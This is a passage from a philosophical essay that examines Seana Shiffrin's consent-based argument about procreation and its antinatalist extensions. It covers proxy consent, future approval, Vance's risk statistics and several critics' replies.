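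In a later paper, *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, Harman (2009) explains how such gladness can be reasonable without justifying the earlier choice. She returns to Parfit's fourteen-year-old, who reasons that if she has a baby now, she will love the child and be glad she did not wait. The girl is right about how she will feel, and her feelings will be reasonable. But she does not love the child yet, so she cannot use that love as a reason to conceive now. If she waits, she will be just as glad of the child she has later. Pallies avoids part of this difficulty by treating future approval as weakening an objection, so the girl's future gladness would not give her a positive reason to conceive.

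He himself makes a similar point about timing. If we were souls in heaven choosing between our actual life and the better one we would have had after the swap, he says, it would presumably be inappropriate to choose the actual one, because we would not yet be attached to anybody in it. This matters because we have to imagine a person giving hypothetical consent beforehand. A soul with no attachments, told that life would leave it worse off, would seem to have little reason of its own to accept. Expected approval is therefore a substitute for hypothetical consent and poor evidence of it.

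In *Transforming Others* (2015), Dana Howard discusses a supposedly true story that also involves broken limbs. An old clown from the Fratellini family said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he had correctly predicted his son's gratitude. The broken legs helped give the son the values by which he later approved of them.

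Howard doesn't dismiss future attitudes altogether, since parents often reasonably insist on piano lessons that a child will only later appreciate. Howard's remedy is to consider what the child would think in each possible future. A Fratellini son with sound legs would presumably have been glad that his father left them alone. We cannot make this comparison for a child who might never exist, because in one of the two futures there is nobody to be glad or sorry. The comparison is meant to reveal when a choice has caused someone to approve of it, and creating the person who approves is the most extreme example of that. Parents can therefore take little reassurance from the fact that no unconceived child will ever reproach them.

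### Parents as proxies

According to Singh, the philosopher Rivka Weinberg argues that paternalism is justified in procreation because children have no consent rights. Singh replies that anyone who imposes serious harm needs an adequate justification, whether or not the person harmed has a right to consent. This seems correct, since we may not burn a baby's arm to make it more handsome, even though a baby has no say in its medical treatment. But the reply moves Singh's argument further away from consent and towards the severity of the harm.

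Weinberg's own test for fair rules, in *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015), adapts a method from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Weinberg asks us to choose rules that would govern both our own birth and our later decisions about having children. For example, a rule against adolescent parenthood would spare us from having adolescent parents, but would also forbid us to have children in our teens.

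The people choosing the rules know that they will exist. Parfit objected that this knowledge biases them, as if they were choosing a rule that disadvantages women while knowing that they would be men. Weinberg replies that existence is not a benefit that some people receive and others go without. But if the choosers take their existence for granted, they can agree only to the conditions of their birth, not to being born.

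In the blog post *Antinatalism and proxy consent* (March 2026), Alexander Pruss proposes that parents consent on the child's behalf, just as doctors normally ask the parents when a child needs an operation. An antinatalist might reply that nobody should make such momentous choices for someone else, but then we would have to let a child with a gangrenous leg die instead of amputating with the parents' permission. Pruss finds this implausible even if the child is unconscious and would die painlessly.

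He also considers the answer that nobody can consent for a person who does not exist. If so, he argues, it would seem just as impossible to violate that person's autonomy, and the antinatalist would have no complaint. He thinks both are possible. Someone could violate a future person's autonomy by building a robot that lies dormant for 25 years and then performs forced cosmetic surgery on a random twenty-year-old. Parents who are afraid of forgetting the paperwork could consent for future children by signing a form that allows emergency amputations for all their present and future children.

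Another answer is that the child will grow into a competent adult who never agreed, but that is equally true after an amputation. Pruss adds that this answer absurdly implies that a couple otherwise forbidden to have children would be allowed to if they discovered that any child of theirs would die painlessly at age four.

These are good answers, but Pruss's medical examples all involve preventing a greater harm. On Shiffrin's account even a painless death is a harm, so the parents who agree to the amputation are in the rescuer's position. To support procreation, Pruss needs a case in which a proxy may accept serious harm for a pure benefit. Most people would expect a surgeon to refuse if parents requested Shiffrin's twenty-IQ-point operation for their healthy daughter. An adult may choose a broken arm for $5 million, but if a father accepted the same offer for his six-year-old son, we would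 think he had abused his authority, even if all the money went into a trust for the boy.

Parents do accept some harms to their children for pure benefits. The bioethicist David DeGrazia, whom Vance quotes, points out that parents push children to become outstanding musicians or athletes, and expose them to danger by letting them play team sports or ride in cars. Vance replies that this justifies only minor harms and acceptable risks. No parent should send a daughter to the Girl Scouts if one scout in twelve developed debilitating chronic pain, however wonderful the Scouts were.

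Cochlear implants, which help profoundly deaf people perceive speech, are a harder case. Howard explains that they generally work best if implanted before the age of three. Many deaf people deny that deafness needs a cure. If they are right about a particular child, the operation may offer only a pure benefit, but few people would say that the parents therefore lack the authority to consent to it. It seems that a proxy may accept moderate harm for a large enough benefit, though not the kind of harm that the Fratellini father inflicted.

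Prospective parents are also unusual proxies. In a hospital, parents permit a surgeon to do something for their child's sake, but people who decide to have a child give themselves permission, usually for something they want very much. Wealthy could not have made his flight acceptable by appointing himself the islanders' guardian and consenting for them. Parents' authority is more respectable than that, but they acquire it by having the child. Parents who sign Pruss's form in advance are consenting to treatment for children who will already exist if they ever need it, so they are not consenting on anyone's behalf to being created.

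## From the gold cubes to having children

Wealthy could not ask the islanders for permission, and parents cannot ask a child before creating it. Shiffrin thinks the likeness goes much further. Her argument has five steps, and antinatalists add a sixth:

1. Wealthy injured Unlucky without his consent, in the course of giving him a pure benefit and not to spare him a greater harm.
2. Someone who does this owes compensation for the injury, even if the injured person is better off overall.
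3. People who have a child impose serious harms on the child without the child's consent.
4. The good that life brings the child is a pure benefit, because nobody is in danger before they are conceived.
5. So, unless some difference between the cases favours parents, parents are liable for the harms that come with the life they give.
6. Imposing serious harm in this way is wrong even for someone who pays compensation, so having children is wrong.

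Shiffrin means step 3 to cover all children, not only those with painful conditions. Everyone faces hard moral decisions, suffers pain, disappointment and loss, and dies. Wealthy's cubes hit only one islander, Unlucky, but no child gets a life free of burdens, so in this respect every child is in Unlucky's position.

Step 4 is compatible with the fact that many of the good things in life relieve harms, as when food ends hunger or friends comfort us in grief. A child is hungry or grieving only because it exists, so its parents cannot count the relief as a rescue. Similarly, dropping a bandage after the gold would not make Wealthy a rescuer, because Wealthy caused the injury.

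### Nobody goes without

Shiffrin points out that Unlucky would have been $5 million poorer if Wealthy had stayed at home, whereas if a couple decide not to have a child, no child goes without anything. She thinks this makes creating people harder to justify than what Wealthy did.

Parents might reply that Wealthy interfered with Unlucky, who was doing perfectly well, whereas a child has no earlier state for its parents to disturb. To answer them, Shiffrin needs her noncomparative account of harm, or something close to it, though she doesn't need it in Unlucky's case.

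### Rights that come later

Another objection is that someone who does not exist has no rights, so conceiving a child cannot violate any. Shiffrin answers with Feinberg's example of someone who hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets it to explode in seven years. The children it will kill have not been conceived yet, but planting the bomb plainly leads to a violation of their rights.

This answers the objection about timing. But the children in the kindergarten would have existed without the bomb, whereas the child in a wrongful life suit would not have existed without the act at issue. The bomb example does not settle the question, raised in MIT OpenCourseWare's handout, of whether it makes sense for someone to have a right that they would not have had if nobody had violated it.

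I think it does make sense, and promises show why.

If you know you cannot keep a promise, you respect the other person by not making it, even though they would have no claim on you unless you made it. In the same way, parents who could not give a child what it would be entitled to can respect that entitlement by not having the child. But this argument applies only if we already know what a child is entitled to. It is plausible that a child has a right to a loving home, but the dispute is about whether a child has a right never to suffer serious harm for the sake of a benefit.

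### The equivocal view

Shiffrin calls her view of procreation equivocal. She holds that having children is always morally problematic, because it imposes heavy burdens on someone who has not agreed to them, but that it is not necessarily wrong all things considered. She thinks it is wrong to have a child without a commitment to share or ease the burdens the child will bear. This resembles the weaker position on Wealthy, on which he may fly if he accepts responsibility for the injuries.

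Shiffrin's main conclusion is therefore about liability. She thinks that if all procreation imposes the burdens of life, it would be arbitrary to hold people liable only in unusual cases. Parents could be liable for a child's serious burdens even if they were not careless, just as Wealthy is liable although he aimed carefully.

She also thinks her view explains why the law makes parents pay child support. If creating a child were morally innocent, she argues, biological parents would have no more duty to look after it than anyone else. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone who takes a neighbour's toddler out in a boat must look after the toddler until they are back on shore, even though there was nothing wrong with the outing. Parents may owe support simply because they knowingly brought about a situation in which somebody depends on them. Shiffrin's explanation is more convincing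 for burdens that go beyond dependence, such as a painful inherited condition that lasts into adulthood.

Shiffrin also concludes that the anonymity of sperm and egg donors should have limits. A child can hardly hold a donor responsible without knowing who the donor is.

According to the MIT handout, Shiffrin doubts that her view would lead everyone to sue their parents. Many families already give enough support, many others could not afford to give more, and people often do not demand what friends and relatives owe them. If the lawsuits came anyway, courts could restrict which claims they hear. The handout raises the case of an adult whose parents could probably afford to give more. Courts could refuse to hear that claim, but Shiffrin still needs to say whether the parents owe the money.

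### From compensation to prohibition

The moderate conclusion is slightly at odds with Shiffrin's view of Wealthy. She leans towards the view that his flight was wrong even if he pays for the injuries. If parents are in his position, they would seem to act wrongly too. She suggests that procreation may be a special case, but as *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* points out, she gives no reasons for this.

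Singh, its author, draws from Shiffrin's argument the principle that we may knowingly do non-trivial harm to someone who has not consented only if we reasonably expect to save them from a greater harm. Procreation fails this test. A parent's commitment to ease the child's burdens, which Shiffrin discusses, would make procreation permissible, but Singh leaves it out of the principle. He doubts that compensating someone later can make the original act permissible, since the act was already right or wrong, though it may reflect well on the person who does it.

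That is true of compensation decided on afterward. But Shiffrin asks for a commitment at the time of the act, and such a commitment can change what someone is doing. A city may act permissibly in taking a family's land for a road if it pays for the land, but not if it intends to pay nothing. Singh could reply that land is not a body, and that nobody may break another person's arm by paying a fixed price. This is reasonable, but it relies on the stronger verdict about Wealthy, which many people do not share. Singh stops short of full antinatalism and considers the debate far from settled. He suggests that an ethics based on dignity rather than welfare might be more favorable to parents.

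David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, defends the prohibition on different grounds. In *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, Erik Magnusson (2022) distinguishes Benatar's two main arguments. One is meant to show that existing is always worse than never existing, the other that human lives are bad in themselves. The first relies on its own asymmetry: the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

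Benatar therefore holds that coming into existence is always a harm overall, while Shiffrin assumes that most lives are a benefit overall. In terms of the gold cubes, Benatar denies that the child ends up richer. Shiffrin accepts that the child does, but asks whether compensation is still owed for the injury. Evidence that most people are glad to be alive is a serious problem for Benatar, but it barely weakens Shiffrin's claim about compensation, because she thinks Unlucky is owed it despite being better off overall.

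### Vance's figures

Vance agrees with Shiffrin that many lives are good, but argues that the risk of something terrible is too high. He imagines a world in which everyone dies suddenly at 40. Barry, an amateur gene editor, releases a virus that gives people another 80 years on average, knowing that a quarter of them will suffer some horrific effect, such as multiple sclerosis or a disposition to murder. Vance thinks Barry acts wrongly even if most of the victims gain overall. He argues that parents do worse, because Barry at least saves people from an early death.

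Vance's example is less clear than he needs it to be. He expects some readers to object to Barry editing everybody's genes even before they hear of any side effects, so their objection may have little to do with the risk. Barry's victims were also healthy people with plans, which is not true of anyone before conception.

To show that parents take a similar risk, Vance lists these chances for a child born in the United States:

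| What may happen to the child | Chance | What the child may do | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe physical violence by a partner | 29% | Physically abuse a partner | 14% |
| Rape | 12% | Commit rape | 3% |
| Disabling chronic pain | 8.5% | Physically or sexually abuse a child | 3% |
| Severe child abuse | 6.75% | Commit murder | 0.5% |
| Suicide | 1.6% | | |
| A seriously disabling disease | 1.5% | | |
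| Being murdered | 0.7% | | |
| Death before the age of five | 0.65% | | |
| **Total** | **60.7%** | **Total** | **20.5%** |

These add up to 81.2%. Vance recognises that the categories overlap and conservatively estimates that at least 25% of children will suffer something truly horrific.

The right-hand side does not belong in that estimate, since committing a murder is not the same as suffering one. Vance has a separate argument about it, that parents should not be complicit in what their children do to others. The gold cubes case has no parallel to this, because a cube that injures one person does not go on to injure others.

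The 60.7% on the left-hand side would be right only if nobody suffered more than one of the harms. If the harms overlapped completely, everyone affected would be among the 29% whose partners are violent. So on Vance's figures, between 29% and 60.7% of children suffer at least one harm, and his 25% looks cautious. But this depends heavily on the figure for domestic violence, without which the range is 12% to 31.7%. If the seven remaining harms were independent, about 28% of children would suffer at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because abuse, chronic pain and suicide tend to affect the same people.

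Vance takes the 29% from a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which, by his account, 32.5% of women and 24.6% of men reported severe violence by a partner. The category includes choking, burning and attacks with a knife or gun, but also being kicked or hit with a fist, so it covers both someone whose partner punched them once and someone whose partner beat them for years. Both have been wronged, but Vance needs harms so bad that a life containing them is not worth starting, even if it is worth living, and few people would think one punch is that bad.

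Other entries need care as well. The 12% for rape is an average of about one woman in five and one man in 26, so a daughter's risk is far higher than a son's. The disease figure counts people who are ill now, so it probably understates the lifetime chance of conditions that begin late, such as Parkinson's. Vance found no data on how many people abuse partners or children, and assumed half as many abusers as victims. The estimate of one in four is therefore less secure than it looks, though even a one in eight chance of something dreadful would still be serious.

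Vance's antinatalism is also conditional. He thinks having children could become permissible if we cured enough diseases and prevented enough violence. Shiffrin's complaint would still apply after those improvements, because people would still be disappointed, grieve and die.

### Exposing and imposing

DeGrazia constructs an antinatalist argument from Shiffrin's premises in order to reject it. In *Creation Ethics and the harms of existence*, a commentary on DeGrazia's book, Leslie Francis describes two replies. One is that parents in favourable circumstances create conditions in which a child is exposed to harms and benefits, rather than imposing harm on the child. The other is that the rule against harming people for pure benefits is only pro tanto, so other considerations can outweigh it.

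The first reply has some force. Wealthy dropped the cube that broke the arm, whereas a child's attacker makes his own decision, and we blame him, not the victim's mother. Singh answers that consent is missing whether parents impose the harm or merely expose the child to it. Vance answers that some risks are too high even to expose a child to, as in his Girl Scouts example. Vance's answer is better, because parents expose children to small risks without their consent every day, and we accept this.

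But the distinction is much less useful against Shiffrin. Francis explains that when a serious disability is certain or very likely from birth, DeGrazia accepts that creating the child looks like imposing harm, and that this counts strongly against creating the child. Death is more certain than any disability, so if predictability makes exposing a child to harm count as imposing it, all parents impose at least one serious harm.

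Shiffrin can largely accept DeGrazia's other reply, since she does not think procreation is always wrong. He lists three things that might outweigh the objection: the parents' freedom to have children, the benefits to the child, and the value of bringing more good into the world. The first needs more support than he gives it. In *A reply to critics of Creation Ethics* (2015), he gives procreative freedom some moral weight but admits that he offers no substantial argument for it.

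Vance thinks such freedom is overridden when other people are in danger. You may not push a boulder off the road into a crowd to reach your dream job on time if there is a 25% chance that it will kill or maim someone. That is surely right, but nobody in the crowd gains anything from the boulder, whereas the gold cubes case is difficult because the person put at risk also benefits.

### Running the argument backwards

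The MIT handout offers a simpler reply. We may be more confident that children cannot generally claim damages from their parents than we are of the premises that imply they can. If so, it is reasonable to conclude that a premise is false, even before we know which one.

The reply is strong against the sixth step, because most people are far surer that having children is often permissible than they are of any theory about falling gold. It is weaker against Shiffrin's own conclusion, because the idea that parents owe their children a good deal for having created them is not absurd. Anyone who uses the reply must also explain why Wealthy should pay for the broken arm but parents should not pay for anything similar.

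Some antinatalists doubt the argument too. Matti Häyry and Sukenick, in *Imposing a Lifestyle*, look for a case against having children that activists could use to persuade opponents. They think Shiffrin was wrong to follow Feinberg in starting from a rescue, since people in need of rescue already exist and want to live. They add that we accept hypothetical consent in other areas of life, so the lack of actual consent is not decisive.

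Häyry and Sukenick suggest that strict product liability might have been a better model. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, and a child could likewise say that none of its troubles would have happened but for its parents' choice. This model is closer to Shiffrin's view than they allow, since she already holds Wealthy liable however carefully he aims. They set this model aside as well, partly because the complaint still concerns a choice made before the child existed. They prefer to argue that societies impose on existing people a way of life in which having children is expected. But they judge arguments partly by whether they will persuade people, and a sound argument may not.

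Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, is more favourable to the argument. He considers three replies. Some philosophers reject the rule against harming people who are in no greater danger. Others accept it but think parents comply with it, through justified paternalism or hypothetical consent. A third group holds that parents may have children if they compensate them or take strong enough measures to reduce the harm. Magnusson finds all three replies less persuasive than they first appear, and concludes that the argument remains a serious challenge to procreation. The third reply, however, is close to Shiffrin's own view, and counts only against the antinatalist conclusion that she declined to draw.

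### A debt to future generations

Rex Lee, whom Vance cites, uses a revised version of Shiffrin's argument to support longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Lee regards future generations as victims of procreation, to whom we owe a better world as restitution. If life eventually became so good that its benefits vastly outweighed its harms, the complaint about consent would no longer apply. On this view the size of the benefit matters, whereas Shiffrin said that a billion-dollar cube would leave Wealthy's duty unchanged. Lee's argument also raises the question of who owes the restitution, since people who never have children have not caused the harm that Lee thinks calls for it.
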